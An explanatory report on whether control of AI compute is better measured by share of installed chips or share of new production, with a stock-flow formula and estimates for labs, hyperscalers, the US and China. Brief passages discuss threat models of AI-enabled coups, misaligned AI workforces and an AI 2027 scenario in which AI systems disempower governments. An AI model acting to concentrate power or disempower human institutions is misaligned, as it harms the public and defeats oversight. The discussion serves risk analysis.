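# Installed AI chips or new chip production: which share measures control of AI compute?

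## What is the difference between holding AI chips and holding the supply of new ones?

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. The computing power these chips supply is called compute, and it is the largest expense for leading AI companies. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Knowing who controls compute therefore helps show who controls AI. One way to measure that control is by the share of installed chips each company or country holds. Another is by the share of newly made chips each one gets. The two shares can differ widely when the world's total stock of chips is growing fast.

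Two hypothetical actors, Alder and Birch, illustrate the difference. Alder holds 60% of the world's installed AI chips and gets 40% of the new ones. Birch holds 20% of the installed chips and gets 60% of the new ones. Everyone else holds the remaining 20% and gets no new chips. Which of the two is closer to controlling AI compute depends on whether control is measured by installed chips or new ones.

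Today Alder can run three times as much AI work as Birch, but Birch receives three new chips for every two that go to Alder. How much Birch's larger share of new chips matters depends on the size of new production relative to the existing stock. If a year's production equals a tenth of the stock, Birch needs more than a decade to catch up. If it equals three times the stock, Birch overtakes Alder within a year. The importance of new supply also depends on which danger is being considered, since an actor who could do something terrible this year would do it with the chips it already has.

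### Stock, flow and units

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The installed stock is all such chips in working order in data centres at a given date, weighted by computing power. New production is the AI computing power that manufacturers produce over a period, usually a year. An actor's stock share is the fraction of the installed stock it controls, and its production share is the fraction of new production it controls.

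Chips also leave the stock each year when they fail or their owners switch them off, and the fraction that leaves is the retirement rate. The turnover rate is annual production divided by the installed stock, and it equals the stock's growth rate plus its retirement rate. If the stock doubles in a year while 5% of the original chips drop out, manufacturers must have supplied new chips equal to 105% of the original stock.

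The weighting matters because a new chip can do far more computing than an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's peak computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used model from 2022. A chip with two and a half times the H100's peak counts as 2.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used this unit to convert OpenAI's disclosed data centre power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Counting only watts would understate the flow of new chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dylan Patel*, that the newest chips deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. A buyer who takes half of this year's new gigawatts may therefore get much more computing power than the same number of gigawatts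 of older chips would provide.

People making public predictions use both measures, often without saying which. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else* reports Musk's forecast that his AI company would pass the rest of the world combined in under five years, which is a claim about the stock. In a February 2026 interview covered by Fortune (2026), Musk predicted that within five years his companies would launch more AI into orbit each year than the cumulative total on Earth. This compares a flow with a stock, and it is a much stronger claim because a single year of such launches would put most of the world's AI compute in space.

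New AI chips depend on three inputs that few firms can provide. Leading-edge fabrication makes the processor using the most advanced processes, currently about 5 nanometres and below. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory on one base. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates leading-edge fabrication, calls its version CoWoS. The input in shortest supply, called the binding input, limits how many finished chips can be made.

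### Owning chips, renting them and deciding who may buy

"Holding" chips can mean several things, most simply owning them. The largest owners are the hyperscalers, the few companies with the biggest data centres, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, may rent most of the chips they use. A lab that rents a chip can use it until the contract ends, but the owner keeps the chip. One table may therefore list a chip under its owner and another may list it under the lab renting it, and both can be correct.

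It can be unclear even who is using a chip. Amazon runs Anthropic's models on its own machines and sells access to its own customers. Patel counts that capacity as Anthropic's because the revenue goes to Anthropic after a split. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the boundary of what OpenAI and Anthropic "use" as ambiguous. Google and Meta present a further difficulty because their AI labs share a parent company with advertising systems that also run on AI chips. The documentation tries to exclude the chips used for advertising.

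Control of supply also includes deciding who may buy. A chip designer that installs few accelerators itself can still choose which customers get thousands of them when supply is short, a decision called allocation. Sellers can also change their terms. IAPS described Google as renting out its chips but not selling them, yet according to Patel, Anthropic was buying them by August 2026. Governments can also block sales through export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, covering access to both the chips and the components used to make them.

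This makes Birch's 60% share less certain than it looks. If Birch owns the factories, it can keep that share for as long as they run, but if it is a customer with a good contract, a supplier or a government can send next year's chips elsewhere. Alder's chips are already in its own buildings, and taking them away would require force or a court order.

### Why a majority?

An actor with more than half of the world's AI compute has more than everyone else combined, which makes half a natural threshold for concern. The more chips an actor controls, the more copies of an AI system it can run, so once those systems can do the work of skilled people, chips become something like a workforce. On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that if current trends hold, a single lab could have more AI labour by the end of the decade than there are people on Earth. He said that if the AIs in two labs were misaligned,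 most of the world's minds would be misaligned, and that if they were perfectly obedient, a few executives would have a great deal of power.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains why that should worry people who trust the executives. Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that dependence. If everyone had AI of similar strength, rival groups could keep each other in check, but the risk grows as access narrows to one or a few projects. The report notes that a project with a temporary lead could extend it by buying more chips. It gives no fraction of world compute at which the checks fail. One argument for half is that the others could in principle match the leader by pooling their chips only if it held no more than half, assuming models of equal quality.

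Another reason is that a large share of compute may tend to grow. Dylan Patel puts the base cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A company that earns much more from each chip than its rivals do can outbid them for new ones. If large shares do grow this way, a warning has to come early to be useful.

### Davidson's outgrowing argument

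The most developed case for half as a tipping point concerns economies. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, makes it in the organisation's post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. He asks whether a country could gain overwhelming power over all others just by growing, without attacking anyone.

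Under ordinary exponential growth it could not. Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size for ever. Davidson expects advanced AI to change this, because an economy could then turn output into more labour, which makes more output, which buys more labour, and the growth rate itself would rise. (Most economists, he notes, do not expect AI to speed up growth so much.) He models the result with a hyperbolic curve,

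Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant common to all. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that two economies start at 60 and 40. The formula sends the larger one to infinity at a finite date, so it can describe only a stretch of history, but the shares along the way are instructive. Halfway to that date the larger economy has 67% of the total, nine-tenths of the way it has 86%, and at 99% of the way it has 98%.

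The argument so far favours whoever is biggest, whatever their share, but trade raises the threshold to 50%. Countries that trade freely with each other grow as one unit, so a bloc with 75% of world output would outgrow a country with the other 25%, roughly the American share. To win without the others' cooperation, a country or bloc must start with more than half. Davidson thinks a country could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but the figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's does, from 1:3 to 8:3.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

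He also does not think that mutual dependence defeats the argument. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. But if output falls by the same proportion everywhere, the leader keeps its majority, and the threat of ending trade may be enough to win it terms that let it extend its lead.

Davidson is more troubled by technology diffusion. Other countries can copy technologies that the leader has to discover, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century. AI companies would want to sell abroad, where much of the world's machinery and manual labour is, so American AI systems might well end up teaching German workers to build robots in German factories. To stop that, a government would have to block sales that make its own citizens richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with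 a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips. The most important question is how fast other countries would copy the leader, which depends heavily on whether their AI is nearly as good.

He also points out that a winning bloc could itself split. If 51 of 100 equal parties can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of those 51 can leave the other 25 behind. Potential members might foresee this and decline to form the bloc. A single country with a working government faces less risk of such a split, and so, presumably, does a single company.

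### From output to chips

Davidson's threshold is a share of economic output. Applying it to compute is an extra step, and the step is shakier than it looks.

An economy can reinvest what it produces, but accelerators produce answers, code and research rather than more accelerators. Their owner must sell or use that work to get more chips from someone else's factory. Alder's 60% of the stock therefore does not generate its own growth in the way that 60% of world output would. The argument also leaves unclear whether new production or installed stock should stand in for output. Output is a yearly quantity, which might suggest new production, but the work that chips do in a year comes from the whole installed stock.

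Chips may spread less easily than ideas. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that a chip is a physical object that a state can locate and control, while algorithms and data are intangible. But copied algorithms let a laggard do more with fewer chips. IAPS gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that matched the performance of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 for roughly a tenth of the training cost, thanks to more efficient algorithms and better chips.

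Davidson does discuss compute in an appendix on whether one company could outgrow the world, but its role there is secondary. A company with a brief lead in AI might lock in that lead by buying "the vast majority" of AI compute, but it would still need more than half of the world's physical capital. He thinks this is unlikely but plausible.

A company could also become dangerous with well under half of the world's AI compute. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that if AI comes to speed up AI research enormously, a company a few months ahead could soon have systems that no one else can defend against. She does not mention any share of compute in this argument. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a well-known scenario in which AI systems disempower governments, projects that the two or three largest developers will each have only 15–20% of global compute at the end of 2027.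 A majority threshold also needs to specify whether it applies to companies or countries, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States already accounted for most of the world's AI supercomputer performance.

No author appears to have set a formal warning line at a majority of either installed compute or new production. The closest is an exchange in the August 2026 podcast, where Dwarkesh Patel asked when OpenAI and Anthropic would take more than half of new compute and when they would have most of all compute. Dylan Patel answered the end of 2027 for new compute and, if the trend continued, towards the end of 2028 for all compute. He called the general drift to centralisation "scary as hell" but proposed no threshold. On his dates, a majority would show up in the installed stock about a year later than in new production.

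## How does a share of new production become a share of the stock?

In Patel's dates, about a year separates a majority of new compute from a majority of all compute. One year of accounts for the imaginary Birch shows how such a gap arises.

Suppose the world starts the year with AI chips equivalent to 100 H100s, and the stock triples to 300 by the end of December. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the real stock tripled in 2025. If 10 of the original 100 fail or go out of use during the year, manufacturers must supply 210 to bring the total to 300. Birch starts with 20, loses 2 of them and gets 60% of the new ones, which is 126. It finishes with 144 out of 300, so its share of the stock rises from 20% to 48%.

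If the stock grows by only 30%, manufacturers supply 40. Birch again gets 60% of production, which is 24, and finishes with 42 out of 130, or 32% of the stock.

### From one year to a formula

The turnover rate rests on the same accounts that economists keep for machines and buildings. A macroeconomics textbook from Macmillan sets the yearly change in a country's capital equal to investment minus depreciation (wear), and *The Solow Growth Model*, another textbook chapter, expresses this as a growth rate. With new production in place of investment and retirement in place of depreciation, it becomes

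F / K = g + d = r,

where K is the installed stock, F is the pace of new production per year, g is the stock's growth rate, d is its retirement rate and r is the turnover rate.

These rates are continuous, like interest compounded every instant instead of once a year. A stock that triples in a year grows by 200%, but its continuous growth rate is 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), because each day's additions enlarge the base for the next day's growth. Adding a retirement rate of 0.10 gives a turnover rate of 1.20. At any moment, manufacturers are producing at a pace that would yield 1.2 times the current stock in a year, and that pace rises as the stock does.

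An actor with a share s of the stock owns sK. It gains pF a year from new production, where p is its production share, and it loses d·sK a year to retirement. Meanwhile the world total grows at rate g, which dilutes whatever the actor holds. Dividing by K gives the speed at which the actor's share changes:

change in s per year = p(g + d) − d·s − g·s = (g + d)(p − s).

A company's share of the stock moves towards its share of new production. It moves faster when the two shares are far apart and when turnover is high, and it stops moving when they are equal. A company with 20% of the stock that gets 20% of new chips stays at 20%, however many chips are produced.

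If p, g and d stay constant, the solution is

s(t) = p + (s₀ − p)e^(−rt),

where s₀ is the stock share at the start, t is the number of years since then, and e is the constant 2.718. Setting s(t) to one half and solving for t gives the time to a majority:

t = ln((p − s₀) / (p − 0.5)) / r,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This has an answer only if 50% lies between the starting share and the production share. An actor that starts with a minority and gets less than half of new production never reaches a majority.

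The gap between an actor's share of the stock and its share of production halves every ln(2)/r years, which is about seven months when the stock triples yearly and r is 1.20. At that rate, chips already installed at the start of a year make up e^(−1.2), or 30%, of the stock at the end of it, so about 70% of the world's AI compute is under a year old.

### How long a majority takes

If Birch gets 60% of new chips, its share of the stock starts at 20%, a gap of 40 points, and reaches 50% when the gap has shrunk to 10. That takes two halvings, or 14 months. If Birch got 80% of new chips, the gap would have to shrink from 60 points to 30, which takes one halving, or 7 months. At 51%, it would have to shrink from 31 points to 1, which takes almost five halvings, or nearly three years.

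The table shows the time an actor needs to go from 20% of the stock to a majority, assuming a retirement rate of 0.10 throughout. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Share of new production | Stock triples yearly | Stock grows 30% yearly | Stock does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 34 months | 9.5 years | 34 years |
| 55% | 19 months | 5.4 years | 19 years |
| 60% | 14 months | 3.8 years | 14 years |
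| 80% | 7 months | 1.9 years | 7 years |
| 100% | 5 months | 1.3 years | 5 years |

(The last column has the same numbers as the first, but in years instead of months, because its turnover rate happens to be one-twelfth as high.) Without growth, manufacturers only replace the chips that drop out of the stock, and even an actor that bought every new chip would need almost five years to hold half the stock.

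A bare majority of production takes a long time to become a majority of the stock because the buyer gets barely more of each new batch than everyone else combined. The buyer has only a fifth of the older chips, so it must wait until newer chips far outnumber them. The wait also depends heavily on the exact share of production. If the stock triples yearly, 52% of production brings a majority in 28 months instead of 34, while 50% never brings one.

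Nobody can measure production shares precisely enough to tell whether an actor is just above or just below half. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 521,000 B200 chips in the first quarter of 2025, with a 90% range from 444,000 to 609,000. News that an actor has just passed half of new production is therefore weak evidence about when, or whether, it will hold half the stock. News that it has reached 70% or 80% would be much stronger evidence.

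The starting share has only a modest effect on the timing. A newcomer that owns no chips and gets 60% of production would have a majority in 18 months, four months later than Birch with its 20%. Errors in the growth rate also have a modest effect. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that pace instead of tripling each year, Birch would need 16 months instead of 14. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a yearly pace of roughly sixfold for additions in 2023. If the stock grew that fast, Birch would need 9 months.

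Alder's position weakens just as quickly. Its share of the stock starts at 60%, 20 points above its 40% share of production, and it loses its majority when that gap has halved to 10 points. With the stock tripling yearly, this takes about 7 months, and Alder still has 57% more computing power by then than it started with. Birch overtakes Alder after 11 months and gets its own majority after 14. For about seven months between the two majorities, nobody has a majority of the stock, although Birch is certain to get one if purchases go on as they are. Without growth, Alder would keep its majority for almost seven years.

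### The formula applied to past figures

A generation of chips can stand in for an actor because it also starts with a small share of the stock and then accounts for most new production. Epoch AI estimates that Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, made up 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips in the first quarter of 2023, 49% a year later and 77% in the last quarter of 2024. Total installed computing power grew about fourfold over those seven quarters. If every new chip had been a Hopper and no older chip had left the stock, Hopper's final share would be 76% according to the formula.

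The match is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. Nvidia kept selling older chips during 2023, which lowered Hopper's share, while retirements of older chips raised it. But new chips do overtake older ones quickly, and Hopper has since been overtaken too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, a single newer model, the B300, came to account for most of the computing power Nvidia sells.

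The formula also works backwards, from two stock shares to the production share that must have connected them:

p = (s − s₀e^(−rt)) / (1 − e^(−rt)).

Epoch AI found that the five largest hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. If the world's stock tripled each year over this period, these hyperscalers must have bought about 72% of new compute on average. That is close to their final share of the stock because only about 12% of the final stock's computing power was there at the start.

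When the stock grows this fast, an actor's share of it mostly reflects what the actor bought in the past year or two. Its stock share and production share can differ widely only if its share of purchases has changed recently. Alder's 60% of the stock and 40% of production would therefore suggest that, until recently, Alder bought a much larger share of new chips than it does now. In a slow-growing stock, the same gap could last for decades, so it would be weak evidence of when the change happened.

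### Why chips are the wrong thing to count

The formula is accurate only if p is a share of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold about 362,000 H20s, a weakened chip it designed for the Chinese market, and 521,000 B200s. A B200 has about 17 times the computing power of an H20. A buyer who took all the H20s and 32% of the B200s would have had 60% of the chips but only 35% of their computing power. Putting 60% into the formula would give this buyer a majority of the stock in 14 months, but a buyer with 35% of new computing power never reaches a majority.

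Counting chips rather than computing power also makes turnover look slower than it is. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled.

The H100-equivalent corrects for this imperfectly. Epoch AI bases it on a chip's rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. Real work also depends on other things, such as how fast memory can feed the processor, and these can differ between chips with the same arithmetic speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running finished models as agents that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold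 in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

How soon Birch would reach a majority depends on the unit. With 60% of production in each case, it would have a majority of 8-bit computing power in about 16 months and of agentic inference capacity in about 10. If the concern is that one actor could run more AI workers than everyone else combined, inference capacity is the better unit, and the warning time is shorter.

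### When the assumptions fail

The calculations so far hold the production share constant. Real buyers build up their share over several years, so the formula can overstate how abruptly their share of the stock changes. If p instead rises by the same number of points each year, then after an initial period the stock share rises at the same speed and trails the production share by 1/r years. (If p rises by c a year, then s = p − c/r also rises by c a year and satisfies the equation for the change in s.) The delay is 10 months when the stock triples yearly, 2.8 years when it grows by 30% a year and 10 years when it does not grow. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay is almost exactly one year, close to the gap between Patel's two dates.

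Epoch AI gives another example of a rising share, which it calls a naïve illustration. Two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. With a retirement rate of 0.10, their purchases would pass half of new production after about 2.4 years, and their holdings would pass half of the stock nine months later. In both cases, a majority of new production is a useful early warning of a majority of the stock because the share of production keeps rising after it passes 50%. If that share stalled at 51%, the stock majority would arrive much later.

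The retirement rate matters little as long as growth is fast. Macmillan's textbook gives a rate of 4% for capital that lasts 25 years on average, and by the same rule a 10% rate means an average life of ten years. If chips lasted five years, the rate would be 20%, and Birch's wait would fall from 14 months to 13. Epoch AI leaves depreciation out of its growth estimates because it considers the effect negligible compared with growth. In a stock that does not grow, retirement is the only source of turnover, and doubling the rate from 10% to 20% would cut Birch's wait from 14 years to 7.

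The formula also applies the same retirement rate to every actor. Alder's chips would be older than Birch's on average, since Alder bought more of its chips earlier. If older chips are retired at a higher rate, Alder would lose its majority a little earlier than the formula implies.

Finally, the formula treats each chip as working from the day it is made. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. A delay that is the same for everyone lengthens each time in the table by that delay, so a wait of one quarter would turn Birch's 14 months into 17. If Birch took longer than its rivals to install its chips, it would fall further behind schedule, and its 60% of new production would overstate its share of new working compute.

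## Who holds today's chips, and who is getting the new ones?

No real company's shares of installed and new chips are as far apart as Alder's or Birch's. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and got about a quarter of the new chips that year. OpenAI and Anthropic may soon be closer to Birch's position. Together they probably used less than a fifth of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, but Dylan Patel expects them to be taking half of all new compute by the end of 2027 (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). China's share of new compute has fallen from about a third in 2022 to less than a tenth now.

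### How Epoch AI estimates sales, owners and users

There is no official count of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI infers their number from company accounts and keeps separate databases of sales, owners and users.

The world total comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the data centre revenue the company reports each quarter among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. Epoch AI counts a chip when its designer delivers it, even if nobody has switched it on. Most estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. After Amazon disclosed its own volumes, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

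Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides these chips among companies. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. After checking those estimates against the customers' capital spending, Epoch AI estimates the 2025 shares of that revenue at 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and rented chips to the cloud company rather than the lab renting them.

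Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the compute that five American labs use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts into 1.7 million H100-equivalents by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia had recently been selling. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, is close at 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors.

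### Growth of the world stock

In March 2025, AI 2027's compute forecast put the world's stock at 10 million H100-equivalents and predicted that it would reach 100 million by the end of 2027. This required the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, with chipmakers producing 1.65 times as many chips each year and each chip becoming 1.35 times as powerful. The starting figure was close to the 9.6 million total from Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates. The growth rate was too low, as it implied about 18 million by the end of 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 20 million. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth given in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running collection of short findings, the world would reach 100 million around September 2027, four months earlier than forecast.

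Sales growth could speed up or slow down. Epoch AI sees some evidence that quarterly sales are growing more slowly than their average rate since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may only be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026.

### Why one page gives 71% and another two-thirds

Epoch AI puts the share held by the five largest hyperscalers at 71% at the end of 2025, but gives "about two-thirds" in a Substack post about the same data. The likely cause is a double count that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on 15 April 2026. Until then, some of Oracle's Nvidia chips were also counted under "Other", which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. That would explain the gap, since the hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100-equivalents are 71% of 20 million but 68% of 21 million.

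The dates fit less well, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) already gives "over 70%" and is dated nine days before the correction. Epoch may have updated that page later. Either way, the two figures describe the same holdings, and 71% is the better one.

### The two shares side by side

In the table below, an asterisk marks a share calculated from Epoch's estimates rather than published by Epoch. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are Patel's and measure gigawatts, not computing power.

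| Actor | Share of the stock | Share of new production | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest hyperscalers | 71%, end of 2025 | 72%, average for 2024–25* | Ownership |
| Google | 25%, end of 2025 | 25%, January–September 2025* | Ownership |
| OpenAI | 11%, end of 2025* | 12%, 2025* | Use |
| Anthropic | 7%, end of 2025* | 9%, 2025* | Use |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 18%, end of 2025* | 21%, 2025*; about 30%, 2026; 40–50%, 2027 | Use |
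| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 5%, end of 2025 | 5%, January–September 2025* | Ownership |
| China | About 10% of compute since 2022 | Under 10%, 2026 | Location |
| United States | 72% of compute since 2022 | About 70%, 2026 | Location |

Google's production share is 2.4 million of the 9.7 million H100-equivalents sold in those nine months, made up of all its TPUs and 9% of the Nvidia chips not made for China. The labs' shares assume that chips take one quarter to install. On that assumption, the world's working stock grew from about 5 million to 16 million during 2025, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows OpenAI's compute growing from 386,000 to 1.74 million.

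For 2025, the two shares are close in every row, as the conversion formula predicts when most of the stock is under a year old. Either measure would therefore have ranked these actors in about the same order.

The hyperscalers' combined share may not rise much further. Nvidia said other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of every hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's sales for that quarter. Google depends less on Nvidia, because TPUs supply almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in its third quarter of 2026. If world sales grew 2.5-fold in a year, TPUs made up between a fifth and a quarter of new compute that quarter, slightly more than their 19% in the first nine months of 2025. But Google now sells some TPUs to Anthropic, so its own share of new compute could fall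 even as TPUs' share rises.

### Patel's forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic

Patel says that OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with less, and that both will end the year above 5. He puts their combined share of the year's additions at about 30%, which may be slightly high. Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts for each lab at the end of the year. If the two labs started with a combined 3.5 gigawatts, they would add 6.5–8.5 during the year, or 22–28% of the roughly 30 gigawatts being added worldwide.

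Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 and the two labs to take 40–50% of that, largely under contracts they have already signed. He expects the world to add roughly another 70 gigawatts in 2028. He agrees that the total would then be over 200 gigawatts, which implies a stock of about 50 at the start of 2026.

Gigawatts understate the labs' share of compute because more of their chips are new, and newer chips do more work per watt. The illustration below uses Patel's figures and counts each gigawatt installed from 2026 onwards as four older ones, the middle of his range of three to five. It shows two scenarios for 2028, in which the labs take either half or three-quarters of that year's additions.

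| End of year | World additions | Labs' share of additions | Labs' share of all gigawatts | Labs' share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 27% | 35% |
| 2028, half | 70 GW | 50% | 35% | 41% |
| 2028, three-quarters | 70 GW | 75% | 44% | 52% |

If the labs keep taking half of new compute, they will not hold a majority of the total by the end of 2028. To reach a majority by then, they would need about 70% of that year's additions. The forecast that they will control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028 therefore depends on their share of purchases jumping again after it reaches half.

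The 70% figure is fairly sensitive to the assumptions. The labs would need about 80% if new chips did only 1.8 times as much work per watt as old ones, which is roughly the gap in rated arithmetic per watt between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell servers on the power figures Epoch AI uses. They would need about 60% if chips kept improving by 50% each year after 2026. The starting stock of 50 gigawatts also looks high. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, Epoch's 20 million H100-equivalents would need only about 22 gigawatts, and starting from that figure lowers the requirement from 70% to 65%.

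Patel himself has doubts about the labs taking 70–80% of additions. He thinks they would have to pay $25–50 million per megawatt instead of today's $10–15 million, and he isn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell them that much compute. The labs' lead in revenue per chip could also shrink if regulation or safety concerns keep their best models off the market.

Supply also limits the labs' growth. On the podcast, Dwarkesh Patel extrapolated from their current growth rate, which would take each lab from 2 gigawatts to 6, then 18, then 54 by the end of 2028. In the last step, the two labs together would add 72 gigawatts, slightly more than the whole world is due to add that year.

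In May 2026, Epoch AI published an illustration in which a pair quadruples its compute each year while the world's compute triples. If the pair had 20% of the world's stock that month, it would pass half of new compute in autumn 2028 and half of the stock in summer 2029, both most of a year later than Patel's dates. But the world's stock has since been growing more slowly than threefold a year. If it grows 2.6-fold a year and the pair's compute still quadruples, the pair would hold half of the stock by the middle of 2028, when it would be taking about 70% of new compute.

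Epoch doubts that such growth could continue for long. Once the leading labs can no longer grow by taking compute from others, quadrupling every year would require global spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

### Could one company get a majority alone?

Neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic has close to a majority of the working stock. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are 11% of it if chips take one quarter to install and 14% if they take two, which is why Epoch AI gives a range of 10–15%. The compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers might add another 25% to OpenAI's total. The five labs that Epoch tracks probably had less than half of the working stock together. The median estimates in Epoch AI's September 2026 update are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million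 for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, which add up to 38% with a one-quarter installation delay. DeepMind could have been ahead of OpenAI, since the 90% range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

If Anthropic and OpenAI together reach 52% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2028, an even split would give each 26%. The split may well be uneven, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If the two labs had equal compute at the end of 2026 and it then grew at those rates, Anthropic would have 64% of their combined compute two years later, which is still only a third of the world's.

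Patel's figures are compatible with AI 2027's up to the end of 2027. His combined 35% for two companies averages about 17% each, and AI 2027 expected 15–20% for each of the largest two or three developers. Patel's forecast sounds more dramatic mainly because it adds two companies together and extends a year further.

Google has the largest share of any single company, but with about 25% of both the installed stock and new production in 2025, it was not moving towards a majority. DeepMind uses only part of this compute. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Google's own models.

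If the warning line were set at half of new production, the two labs together would be close to it, but any company alone would be far from it. A combined majority would matter if both labs' models shared a failure, or if the two companies merged or colluded. It would matter much less if the worry is that one group of executives could overpower everyone else, because each lab would have the other as a well-equipped opponent.

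### The United States and China

A company from one country can own chips located in another, so national shares depend on whether one counts by owner or by location. Patel counts by location. He says that in 2022 the United States was adding 45–50% of the world's new AI compute and China 30–35%, and that now about 70% of new capacity goes into American data centres and less than 10% into Chinese ones. He attributes the change partly to American export controls and partly to American investors' greater willingness to bet on start-ups.

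China's large share in 2022 has almost no effect on today's stock, because the 2022 sales in Epoch AI's data make up less than 2% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The US figure is close to Patel's figure of 70% for current additions.

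Smuggling makes China's share harder to measure. The estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025 leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them would add about 3 percentage points to China's share at the central figure and about 8 at the top of the range, which would still leave it far below the American share.

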